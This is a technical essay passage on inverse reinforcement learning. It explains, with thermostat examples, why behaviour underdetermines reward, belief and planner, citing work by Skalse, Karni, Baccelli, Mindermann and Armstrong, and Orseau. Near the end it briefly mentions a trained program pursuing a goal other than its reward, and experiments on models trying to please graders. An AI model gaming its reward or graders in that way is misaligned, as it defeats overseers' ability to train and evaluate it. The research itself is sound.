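The thermostat's reward also depends on the room's next state, but only the average over next states affects which policy is best. With the heater off, a warm room stays warm three times out of four. The reward is 1 if it stays warm and 0 if it cools, so the average is 0.75. A reward of 0 for staying warm and 3 for cooling has the same average, although it seems to favour a cold room. Researchers call this change redistribution. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,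 prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can turn the first into the second by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

An optimal policy leaves even more of the reward undetermined, including the thermostat's heating cost, because it shows only which policy ranks first, not how the others rank. The 2016 paper *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats this sort of uncertainty as experimental, meaning that the observed behaviour is optimal under two different rewards but behaviour in another environment might tell them apart.

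### What mistakes reveal

A planner that sometimes makes mistakes gives away more about its reward than an optimal one. Cao and colleagues write out every reward that fits an entropy-regularised planner. If π is the observed policy and λ is the weight on randomness, the compatible rewards are

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where the sum is over next states s′. The function v assigns a number to each state, and the observer can choose it freely. Each choice gives exactly one reward, and v is then the value function for that reward. The number of free choices equals the number of states. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers.

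Suppose a noisy thermostat heats a cold room 80% of the time and a warm room 20% of the time, with λ at 1 and γ at 0.9. Here are two of the rewards that fit:

| Room | Action | Frequency | Reward if both rooms have value 0 | Reward if cold has value 0 and warm has value 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | heat | 0.8 | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| cold | off | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| warm | heat | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.61 |
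| warm | off | 0.8 | −0.22 | 3.03 |

If warm and cold rooms have the same value, the thermostat heats a cold room because heating has the higher immediate reward. If a warm room has a value of 10, heating a cold room has a much lower immediate reward than leaving the heater off, and the thermostat heats only because of future reward. According to Cao and colleagues, the basic difficulty of the inverse problem is that behaviour reflects immediate and future rewards together. They add that many methods tacitly assume a constant value function, which amounts to assuming the agent is short-sighted.

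The two rewards differ only by shaping, with the signs reversed. If the observer knows that the reward is 1 for a warm room less some cost for heating, the frequencies determine that cost, because they show how much reward the planner loses with each mistake.

### The same reward in two rooms

Cao and colleagues also show that a second environment can remove the remaining ambiguity in the reward. They consider two entropy-regularised agents with the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount rates. If these differ in the right way, the agents' behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant. Behaviour can't determine the constant, because adding one to the reward doesn't change what either agent does.

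To see why it works, move the noisy thermostat to a better-insulated house, where a warm room with the heater off stays warm 95% of the time instead of 75%. With the potentials used earlier, shaping would add an average of −3.25 to "off" in a warm room in the first house, but −1.45 in the second. A reward that depends only on the present room and the action can't include both amounts. Checking the other entries rules out all other potentials except constant ones. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the reward stays ambiguous if non-trivial potentials in the two environments lead to the same shaped reward.

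The environments also have to differ enough. Cao and colleagues note that when the equations are close to degenerate, small errors in the estimated frequencies become large errors in the reward. For the thermostat, halving the difference in insulation roughly doubles the error in the reward.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that reward depends only on the state and action. The thermostat's original reward also depends on the next state. Shaping adds 9, −1 or −10 to particular transitions, the same amounts in every house. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this kind of shaping preserves optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are, so adding more houses wouldn't distinguish the shaped reward from the original. Adding a second discount rate would, but it is hard to see how anyone could change an animal's discount rate without also changing its reward.

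### Choosing the tasks

An observer who can design the tasks can do even better. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) split a person's reward into a part that stays the same across tasks and a known part specific to each task. For a self-driving car, the constant part might reward courtesy to pedestrians, and the task-specific part might reward parking. The person acts optimally for the sum of the two, and the observer wants to find the constant part, which depends only on the state.

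The method is a binary search. The observer picks a reference state, gives it a reward of 0 and makes it impossible to leave. In every other state, one action keeps the person there and another moves them to the reference state. The observer then adds a known reward R to a state's unknown reward θ. The person stays if θ + R is above 0 and leaves if it is below.

Suppose every reward is between −1 and 1, and θ is 0.37. With no payment the person stays, so θ is at least 0. With a payment of −0.5 they leave, so θ is at most 0.5. With −0.25 they stay, so θ is at least 0.25. Each task halves the range, and the observer can search all the states at the same time, so seven tasks are enough to find every reward to within 0.01. Because the payments have a known size, the observer also learns the scale of the reward, which can't be learned from an optimal policy in one ordinary task.

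This guarantee disappears if the observer can't choose the tasks, since the same task might come up every time. In that case the observer can copy what the person did the first time. More generally, Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that proposes a policy for each new task and sees a demonstration only after a mistake, defined as a loss above ε. With d unknown rewards, the number of mistakes is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), whatever the tasks are. An observer can therefore learn to act well on someone's behalf without identifying their reward.

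The binary search suits a cooperative person better than a gazelle calf, because nobody knows how to give a calf rewards measured in units of its own reward function. The method also needs an agent that works out the best policy again for every task.

### Which differences matter

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for this. A source of data is good enough for a purpose if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. They work out what several kinds of data leave open, assuming unlimited data:

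| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised planner | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible transitions |

Any of these is enough to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. Noisy comparisons can reveal more about the reward than noiseless ones. A perfectly consistent judge shows only which of two stretches of behaviour is better, but if a judge makes more mistakes when the two are close, the error rate also shows how much better it is. The size of that difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. The observer can infer it only if the mistakes follow exactly the pattern the observer assumes.

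Using the reward in a new environment is riskier. The redistributed reward, which gives 0 when a warm room stays warm with the heater off and 3 when it cools, ranks every policy correctly in the original room. But if better insulation kept a warm room warm forever, leaving the heater off would yield 1 per step under the true reward and 0 under the redistributed one, while heating would yield 0.3 under both. Someone who relied on the redistributed reward would therefore heat a warm room forever.

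Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, redistribution can give an action any expected reward. The result depends on allowing rewards to vary with the next state. This modelling choice, which also limited what one could learn from a second room, makes it less safe to reuse the recovered reward in a new environment.

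### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Real planners won't match the assumed one exactly. For example, most methods assume a constant discount rate, but Skalse and Abate (2024) cite extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate changes with the delay, describes people better. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they study how much harm a small error in the assumed planner can do. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, when the rewards rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

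They prove that if the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to be closer to the true one than an unrelated reward would be. Suppose the true rate is 0.89 and the observer assumes 0.9. Any reward that fits the behaviour will still fit after shaping with a rate of 0.9. But at the true rate this shaping doesn't quite cancel, and leaves a bonus of 0.01 × Φ for entering each state. If Φ is 1,000 for a warm room, the bonus is 10 per step, which outweighs a heating cost of 0.7 and makes constant heating the best policy. A similar result holds for transition probabilities, where redistribution causes the problem.

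Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward. Two thermostats might choose almost at random, one heating 50.1% of the time because it has a slight reward for heating, and the other 49.9% because it has a slight penalty. An observer whose estimate is off by 0.2 percentage points could infer the opposite of the true reward. Skalse and Abate prove that such reversals are possible for any planner whose policy varies continuously with the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reports that in environments with continuous actions, tiny errors in the assumed planner can also lead to almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

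These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to defeat a guarantee. An observer who knows that no reward in the thermostat's room is larger than 1 could rule out the one with a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. They also cite experiments in which a wrong planner led to large errors that shrank as the planner became more accurate. So the theorems give good reason to check an inferred reward, but they don't show that inference usually fails.

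Some mistakes about the planner do little harm even in theory. If the observer is wrong about how noisy a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised planner is, the inferred reward is the true one multiplied by a positive number, so it still ranks policies correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the same mistake for an expert whose choices are partly random. The expert's shortfall from the best policy, measured by the assumed planner's standard, grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch produces a very small shortfall.

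An observer who assumes the wrong planner can still recover a precise reward. Suppose the noisy thermostat has no planner, and in every house a loose contact makes it heat cold rooms 80% of the time and warm ones 20% of the time. An observer who assumes an entropy-regularised planner and compares the two houses will find exactly one reward, apart from a constant. This is the reward from the earlier table in which both rooms have value 0, so the thermostat appears to be rewarded for doing what it does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that when behaviour doesn't come from the assumed planner, the reward implied by the model is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

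The definition therefore only partly meets the standard of determinacy for reward. An observer who knows the interface, the transition probabilities, the discount rate and the planner can use behaviour to narrow the reward to an exactly specified family, and the right experiments can reduce that family to one function, up to a constant. But although the loose thermostat's behaviour in the two houses is consistent with the assumed planner, the observer needs some other reason to believe that the thermostat has one.

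## Separating beliefs and planning from reward when none is known

The thermostat with the loose contact seemed to have a precise reward only because the observer assumed a planner it didn't have. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner has to split the agent function into a reward function and an inference engine, which is everything that turns a history into a choice. A designer writes both parts and combines them, but the observer sees only the agent function, which many different pairs could have produced.

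Decision theorists studied a simpler version of this problem well before the term "inverse reinforcement learning" existed. They treated the planner as known by assuming that people maximise expected utility, and asked whether a person's choices reveal their beliefs.

### Beliefs multiplied by rewards

Suppose a thermostat can't tell whether the room is cold. It earns a reward only for the right setting, which is "heat" in a cold room and "off" in a warm one. The expected reward of heating is then the probability that the room is cold times the reward for heating a cold room. Here are two thermostats with different beliefs and rewards. (The thermostat examples in this section are illustrations and come from no source.)

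| | Thermostat A | Thermostat B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the room is cold | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reward for heating a cold room | 8 | 5 |
| Probability that the room is warm | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reward for staying off in a warm room | 4 | 10 |
| Expected reward of heating | 4 | 4 |
| Expected reward of staying off | 2 | 2 |

We get B's rewards by multiplying A's by 0.625 in a cold room and by 2.5 in a warm room. This cancels the change in the probabilities, so A and B would also make the same choice from any other set of options whose rewards we converted in this way. They behave the same even though A has no idea whether the room is cold and gains more from being right about a cold one, while B is fairly confident that the room is cold and gains more from being right about a warm one.

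New evidence doesn't separate the two thermostats either. Suppose a sensor that both know to be right 80% of the time reads "warm". A's probability of cold falls to 0.2, so heating is worth 1.6 and staying off is worth 3.2. B's falls to 0.5, so heating is worth 2.5 and staying off is worth 5. Staying off is worth twice as much as heating to each, so both switch off. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, proves this in general. If two such agents update by Bayes' rule, their expected utilities after any observation differ only by a common factor, so they always rank their options in the same order.

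Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argues that the best-known account of how choices reveal beliefs avoids this problem only by a tacit convention. In that account, published in 1954, Leonard Savage gave axioms for preferences between acts, where an act specifies a consequence for every possible state of the world. Anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with probabilities that appear to be unique. Karni argues that they are unique only if we assume that a consequence has the same utility in every state. The axioms don't imply this assumption, and the choices that Savage's theory considers can't test it. An observer who assumed that the right setting is equally valuable to A and B in both rooms would attribute to them a 2/3 probability that the room is cold, which neither thermostat believes.

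Baccelli (2019) explains the convention in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* with an example based on one by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. Suppose also that someone who values money in proportion to its amount is indifferent between a dollar if the event happens and a dollar if it doesn't. An observer who measures utility in dollars infers that this person gives the event a probability of 1/2. But the same person is indifferent between two euros if the event happens and one euro if it doesn't, so an observer who measures utility in euros infers a probability of 1/3. The choices are consistent with both, and with any other probability strictly between 0 and 1.

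### Betting on an operation

A case that Robert Aumann described in a letter to Savage shows why this matters. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and someone wants to infer his estimate of her chances from his bets. Suppose he thinks the chances are even, but money would be worth half as much to him if she died. He will then be indifferent between $100 if she lives and $200 if she dies. His bets make him look as if he gives her a 2/3 chance of survival.

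Some of Mr. Smith's reactions to his wife's death would show up in his bets. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes a version of him who would become more cautious about money as a widower, so that the utility of x dollars would be √x instead of x. For a $100 prize, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives (expected utility 10) than on her death, which he thinks has a 50% chance (expected utility 5). For a $9 prize, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 1.5, so he would rather bet on her death. This reversal violates Savage's axioms, so an observer would know that something was wrong. If her death instead made money worth half as much to him, his bets would satisfy every axiom but still mislead the observer about his beliefs.

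One solution is to ask Mr. Smith about imaginary cases. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler and colleagues, 1983) derives both probabilities and utilities by requiring a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those he would have if the states had given probabilities. If Mr. Smith says that he would still want $200 against $100 if the chance of survival were known to be 50%, the observer learns that money would lose half its value and can account for this when interpreting his real bets. Baccelli discusses a related method and concludes that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. An observer can ask Mr. Smith about such preferences, but not a gazelle calf, which can't answer hypothetical questions.

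Another approach uses the agent's influence over what happens, which most agents in reinforcement learning have. Suppose a thermostat can set a vent in two ways. One makes the room cold with probability 0.5, and the other makes it cold with probability 0.8. An observer who wants to substitute different beliefs has to multiply the rewards in a cold room by some factor a and the rewards in a warm room by some factor b, and divide the probabilities by the same factors. The new probabilities must still add up to 1 for each vent setting:

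0.5/a + 0.5/b = 1

0.8/a + 0.2/b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so only the original beliefs fit. One vent setting would give one equation with two unknowns, which is why the observer could not tell A and B apart. Baccelli proves that this method works whenever the agent can bring about at least as many independent probability distributions as there are states. He assumes, among other things, that exerting influence does not itself make the agent worse off and that the factors a and b don't depend on what the agent does. Karni allows exerting influence to make the agent worse off, as when someone goes on an unpleasant diet to avoid a heart attack, but then the observer also needs to see how the agent's choices change after it receives sufficiently varied information.

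These results are encouraging for the definition, because they recover beliefs and utilities together from behaviour. But they assume that the agent combines beliefs and utilities in a known way. Some of Baccelli's results cover other rules, such as judging each act by its lowest expected utility across several probability distributions. An observer can then sometimes identify beliefs even if the agent has no influence, but may recover a mixture of the agent's beliefs and its dislike of uncertainty.

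### When the planner is unknown

People don't follow any of these rules exactly, because they forget things, plan badly and act on false beliefs. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer about someone's reward without assuming how rational the person is. They assume the observer already knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, so watching the person would add no information.

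In this framework, the planner p includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The person's behaviour can't rule out any reward function, because a planner that produces π whatever the reward is would be compatible with all of them.

Here are five pairs that are compatible with the ordinary thermostat:

| Planner | Reward |
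|---|---|
| Finds the policy with the highest return | 1 for a warm room, less 0.7 for heating |
| Finds the policy with the lowest return | −1 for a warm room, plus 0.7 for heating |
| Follows the ordinary rule whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the ordinary rule, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following the ordinary rule, 0 otherwise |

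The top row is the pair the designer intended. The second reverses both signs, so the reward penalizes warm rooms and the planner always chooses the action with the lowest reward. Mindermann and Armstrong call the last three pairs degenerate, because one can write them down for any policy without learning anything about what the agent is trying to do.

All five pairs predict the same behaviour, so someone who only wanted to predict the thermostat could use any of them. The choice matters to someone who wants to extract the reward and pursue it more effectively. A system that maximised the reward in the second row would leave the room cold and, where it could, run the heater needlessly. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a worst-case theorem for an observer who can't rule out any reward. Whatever policy the observer adopts on the person's behalf, under some reward it will fall short of the best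 policy by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy under any reward.

This ambiguity is also harder to remove than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which observing behavior in a second environment could sometimes eliminate. A planner can make different mistakes in different environments, so observing the person in more of them needn't narrow down the reward.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

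Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this preference doesn't rule out degenerate pairs, even though such pairs look contrived.

They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair generates the policy. This takes only a short additional instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Given the policy, another short instruction generates a degenerate pair, such as "follow this policy whatever the reward" with a reward of zero. Every degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

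Reversing both signs also adds very little complexity. If a program generates a planner and a reward, adding two minus signs gives the opposite reward and a planner that does the opposite. A preference for simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

The results depend on the programming language, since one could be designed to express the intended pair as a single symbol. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, like reversing a sign, take only short programs. This seems fair, because an observer would have to know the intended pair already to build a language around it.

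They also argue, but don't prove, that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main argument is that a reasonable pair contains a lot of information about mistakes. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine, and for each person. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and their answers can depend on their culture or the order of the questions. Finally, despite a very long effort, nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to a reasonable pair.

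### Whether the reasonable pair could be the simplest

These arguments don't rule out that the reasonable pair is the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. A degenerate pair has to include the policy, and the shortest program for the policy might be the reasonable planner applied to the reasonable reward. The degenerate pair would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because it would contain the reasonable pair plus some extra instructions.

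For example, a chess program's planner searches through possible moves, and its reward is 1 for a win. Listing its move in every position would take an astronomically large table, but the search program and the rules of chess are short. The simplest way to write "do whatever this program does" is therefore to include the search program with its reward, then add an instruction to ignore any other reward. If shorter programs start with more weight, as they do in AIXI, each additional bit halves the weight, so a 20-bit instruction would make the degenerate pair about a million times less likely. A slightly more complex pair can therefore be much less probable, and a preference for simplicity could work well here.

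The ordinary thermostat is the opposite case. Its policy is a table with two entries, which is shorter than a reward with a heating cost plus a planner that can maximise any reward. The simplest pair is therefore degenerate, even though the designer worked out the policy from a reward. Whether a person is more like the chess program or the thermostat depends on how brains work. If evolution and learning produced a general ability to plan and a fairly separate set of desires, the reasonable pair could be close to the shortest description. If they produced thousands of overlapping habits, drives and rules of thumb, an observer would have to add the division into planner and reward, which would take extra information.

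Mindermann and Armstrong's point about mistakes is relevant, but it proves less than it may seem to. The reasonable pair contains information that the policy lacks, including which actions are mistakes. But so does any program that generates the policy, because many programs generate the same policy and each contains its own details. The extra information makes the reasonable pair more complex only if the shortest program for the behaviour doesn't already contain it. The lack of a known simple method isn't strong evidence either, because people took thousands of years to find fairly simple laws of physics.

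A similar argument applies to physics. Instead of describing the world with short laws acting on initial conditions, we could say that the initial conditions are empty and the laws list everything that ever happens. Physicists aren't troubled by this, which suggests that something is wrong with the argument. But physicists can set up new initial conditions in a laboratory and see whether the laws still hold, whereas nobody can give a person a new reward function and watch the same planner work on it, although paying someone to win a game comes close.

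This defence of simplicity does not rule out the reversed signs. A chess program that maximises a reward of 1 for winning is exactly as long as one that minimises a reward of −1 for winning, so neither has a meaningful advantage. A double negative like this would be harmless in the laws of physics, because people use the theory as a whole, but it matters a great deal here because someone may want to use the reward without the planner.

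### Assumptions that restore the split

The weak assumption that the agent does better than chance by the standard of its own reward is enough to rule out the reversed signs. It excludes the pair with the reversed reward, because the ordinary thermostat does as badly as possible under that reward. It also excludes the degenerate pair in which the agent takes the lowest immediate reward. The pair with a reward of zero fails too, because every policy then earns the same and none beats chance.

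The pair that rewards the thermostat for following its own rule still passes. An observer could exclude it by assuming that reward depends only on the state of the room, but that would also exclude the designer's reward, which includes a penalty for the action of heating. The observer could instead let reward depend on the action only through a simple penalty for each one. That works for the thermostat, but only because we know what a sensible reward for a thermostat looks like.

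Assumptions of this kind, which Mindermann and Armstrong call normative, specify what counts as nearly rational behaviour and which rewards are plausible. They can't be derived from observation alone. People must share some of them, because they routinely judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Even the claim that agents do better than chance is substantive, because a gambler who keeps losing money he wants to keep may be doing worse than chance by his own standard.

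Researchers already use stronger assumptions. Some restrict the planner to a short list of biases, such as a tendency to discount the near future too steeply, and infer the size of each bias along with the reward. This can work well if the person's real mistakes are on the list. Others start with a planner that makes random errors and let it adapt to systematic ones, which assumes that people are nearly rational. A third method is to learn the planner on tasks where the reward is known and then use it elsewhere. For example, one could study how a person loses at chess, assuming they want to win, and apply the result to how they plan a week. This works only if the person plans the same way in both cases.

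### Reward written as a probability

The alternatives so far have been different combinations of beliefs, planners and rewards. Some researchers go further and write the reward itself as a probability, an approach called control as inference. An agent chooses an action by assuming that it will succeed and inferring which action it probably took. The usual algorithms for reasoning from evidence can then also choose actions.

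Suppose the agent begins with a probability π₀(a) of taking each action a, before considering reward. Let the probability of "success" after a be proportional to exp(r(a)), where r is the reward. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a given success is

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)) / Σ π₀(b) exp(r(b)),

where the sum is over all actions b. Since exp(ln 3) is 3, an advantage of ln 3 in reward, about 1.1, makes an action three times as likely relative to its alternative. Here are three thermostats in a cold room:

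| Initial probability of heating | Reward for heating minus reward for staying off | Final probability of heating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ln 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | −ln 3 | 0.75 |

The first starts with no tendency either way and heats because of the reward. The second has a habit of heating and no reward. The third has such a strong habit of heating that it usually heats even though the reward favors not heating. An observer who sees only the final policy can't tell which is which, because the policy depends on π₀(a) and exp(r(a)) only through their product. The same problem arose with A and B, where choices revealed only the product of a probability and a reward.

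Applied literally over several steps, this method also changes what the agent does. Suppose a safe action always earns −1, while a risky one earns 0 or −10 with equal probability. The expected rewards are −1 and −5, so an ordinary planner picks the safe action. But the probability of success is exp(−1), about 0.37, after the safe action and about 0.5 after the risky one. An agent that assumes success therefore prefers the risky action, in effect assuming it will be lucky. The usual remedy is to let the assumption of success change the agent's actions but not the probabilities in its environment, which gives the entropy-regularised planner when π₀ is uniform. So a designer has to decide which probabilities represent beliefs about the world, even when a single formula contains everything.

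Active inference, which grew out of Friston's free energy principle, also replaces reward with probabilities. An agent has a preferred distribution over its observations. It acts to make its future observations match that distribution and to reduce its uncertainty about the world. A preferred distribution of 0.75 for "warm" and 0.25 for "cold" plays the same role as a reward that is ln 3 higher for warm than for cold.

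Maximising this reward isn't quite equivalent to matching the distribution. An agent that maximised the reward would keep the room warm all the time if it could. An agent that tried to match the distribution, and had no uncertainty left to reduce, would prefer a room that was cold a quarter of the time. The designer can bring the two closer by making the preferred probability of "warm" almost 1. People who build active inference agents usually specify the preferred observations separately from the model of how the world produces observations, even though advocates of the approach regard it as an advantage that the agents need no separate reward. Because the builders wrote both parts, they know which is the goal and which is the set of beliefs, but an observer who had only the resulting behaviour would not.

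### Language models and their starting point

The exchange between initial probability and reward appears in a common way of training language models. To stop a text predictor from drifting too far when they train it with reward, developers often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the original. If the penalty has weight β, the best possible policy is

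π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

where x is the conversation, y is the reply and π₀ is the original model. This is the formula for control as inference, with the text predictor supplying the initial probabilities.

Suppose a finished model gives a cautious answer 75% of the time and a bold one 25% of the time. The original model may have given each answer equally often, with the cautious one earning β ln 3 more reward. Or the original model may already have given the cautious answer 75% of the time, because such answers were three times as common in its training text, with both answers earning the same reward. The finished model would be the same either way, so nobody can tell from its replies alone whether the caution came from the reward or the text.

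The developer can tell the two cases apart because the original model still exists. In the first case, dividing the new probabilities by the old ones gives 1.5 for caution and 0.5 for boldness, a ratio of 3, which corresponds to a reward difference of β ln 3. In the second case, both numbers are 1. If training reached the best policy, this method recovers the reward up to a constant for each conversation. But that is the reward used in training, and the trained system may be pursuing something else, as with the program that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin.

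The same ambiguity affects experiments that change what a model believes. The synthetic documents that Højmark and colleagues used may have changed the models' beliefs about graders, whom the models were trying to please, or may simply have made the models more likely to write code with the favoured feature. The comparison without a grader counts against the second explanation, under which praise for a feature should have had a large effect there too.

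### A fact about the agent or a convention

An observer needs some further principle to recognise a goal, and Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary. If they are right, the split into beliefs and reward is a convention. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* likewise treats preferences as something people find by adopting a certain attitude to one another. It distinguishes this stance from Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it better. People use the preference stance to find out what others want so that someone can satisfy it.

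At least some splits seem to be more than conventions. Baccelli imagines asking a political expert who will win an election. She expects a candidate she detests to win, but she won't bet on him, because she thinks his victory would be such a disaster that money would no longer matter to her. Someone who inferred her beliefs from her bets would make a bad forecast. Her real belief is useful to other people because it responds to evidence about the election, and a belief invented to fit her bets would not be a reliable substitute.

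A wrong split can also lead to wrong predictions. In Karni's 2007 paper, an employer-like figure designs a contract for someone whose actions affect the outcome. The designer knows all the person's initial preferences and knows that the person updates by Bayes' rule, but attributes the wrong initial beliefs to him. The contract then fails to give him the right incentives once new information arrives. Some facts about behaviour therefore distinguish the correct beliefs from the wrong ones here, so the choice between them isn't entirely arbitrary.

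Two descriptions that imply the same behaviour may differ in whether they are true of the agent's mind. *Realism and representations in decision theory* makes this point about several versions of expected utility theory, which determine the same preferences but aren't all psychologically equivalent. Suppose thermostat A's chip stores the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 and the rewards 8 and 4, while B's stores the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and the rewards 5 and 10. A third chip, C, stores only the products of probability and reward, which are 4 and 2 for both A and B. When the sensor reads "warm", C multiplies these by 0.2 and 0.8, gets 0.8 and 1.6, and switches off. C behaves like A and B after every reading, but it stores no separate probabilities or rewards. An observer could still describe C as having both, but only A and B actually store them separately.

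Giving the chips a second job shows the difference. Suppose an engineer connects a window, with a reward of 1 for opening it when the room is warm and 1 for keeping it closed when the room is cold. Under the probabilities A already has, both actions have the same expected reward, while B's probabilities lead it to keep the window closed. C can't do the job until someone supplies it with probabilities. This test requires the engineer to know the new reward, much as the binary search for a person's reward required payments of known size.

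Looking inside a system still requires a way to recognise a belief or a reward. In an online discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a complete and perfect model of the human brain wouldn't help to find a person's preferences without a function that takes the state of the brain and returns its beliefs, preferences and biases. He was right that some such function is needed, since the numbers in a chip don't come with labels, but an observer can look at how the system uses them. There is good reason to call a stored quantity a belief if it changes with evidence and many different decisions use it, and a reward if it stays the same when evidence arrives and determines which outcomes the system works towards. These criteria are assumptions too, but they are the same for every system, and a system can fail to meet them, as C does.

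Artificial agents differ in whether they store beliefs and rewards separately. R-Max keeps its rewards in their own table, so an engineer could change one entry and see it plan differently at once. DQN stores only action values, so it has no such entry to change. An action value of 0.7, for example, might come from a guaranteed reward of 0.7 or a 70% chance of a reward of 1.

Psychologists use a similar behavioural test on animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make that food unattractive by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. If the rat presses less when it returns to the lever, its behaviour must depend on both what it expects the lever to do and how much it now wants the food. If it presses as much as before, the lever press is closer to a habit in which the two are no longer separate. Moderately trained rats tend to press less, while heavily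 trained ones often continue, so the same animal may separate expectation from desire for one action but not for another.

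## Tests of whether a system is better described as an agent

On Daniel Dennett's view, a system is an agent if treating it as one is a good way to predict what it will do. This test uses only the system's behaviour, so an observer can apply it without looking inside to check whether the system stores beliefs and rewards separately.

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do, which he calls stances. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of. The design stance uses what the system is for, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven because they set it for seven. The intentional stance treats the system as rational. One works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then expects it to do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true.

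*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses how well the intentional stance works for a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing program. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, so "it wants to win" is far shorter. The thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "heat when it's cold", and the intentional one, "keep the room near the set temperature", are about equally simple.

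The intentional stance has become more tempting as AI systems do more on their own. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. But a goal predicts behaviour only together with beliefs. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains, someone watching an animal can be fairly sure that it wants things like food and safety, so they can infer its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain.

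### Comparing agents with devices

"A good way to predict" could mean many things, and Orseau and colleagues make it exact. They call a system a device if the observer describes it directly by a rule from past inputs and outputs to the next output. They call it an agent if the observer describes it by a utility function and works out its behaviour from that. Most behaviour fits both kinds of description to some degree, so they ask which kind makes the observed behaviour more probable. If the two start with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives

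P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and M_d is the same average over all the device rules. The averaging works like Occam's razor because a family of descriptions that could fit almost any behaviour spreads its probability over many behaviours, leaving little for the one that occurred.

They tested this with a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a maze containing four coloured balloons. The agent family has four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, they calculated the best moves from every square. To allow for mistakes, they assumed the triangle picks a best move with probability 1 − ε, and they averaged over different values of ε.

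The devices respond only to the kind of square in front (wall, empty or one of the four colours) and to their own last move. There are therefore 24 contexts, and about 280 trillion rules that assign one move to each. The calculation can handle each context separately, so it doesn't need to go through the rules one by one. The first time a context comes up, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle keeps moving right in that context, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7.

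| What the triangle does | Better description | Roughly how many times more probable |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million |
| turns whenever it meets a wall | device | over 30 million |
| goes straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 900 |
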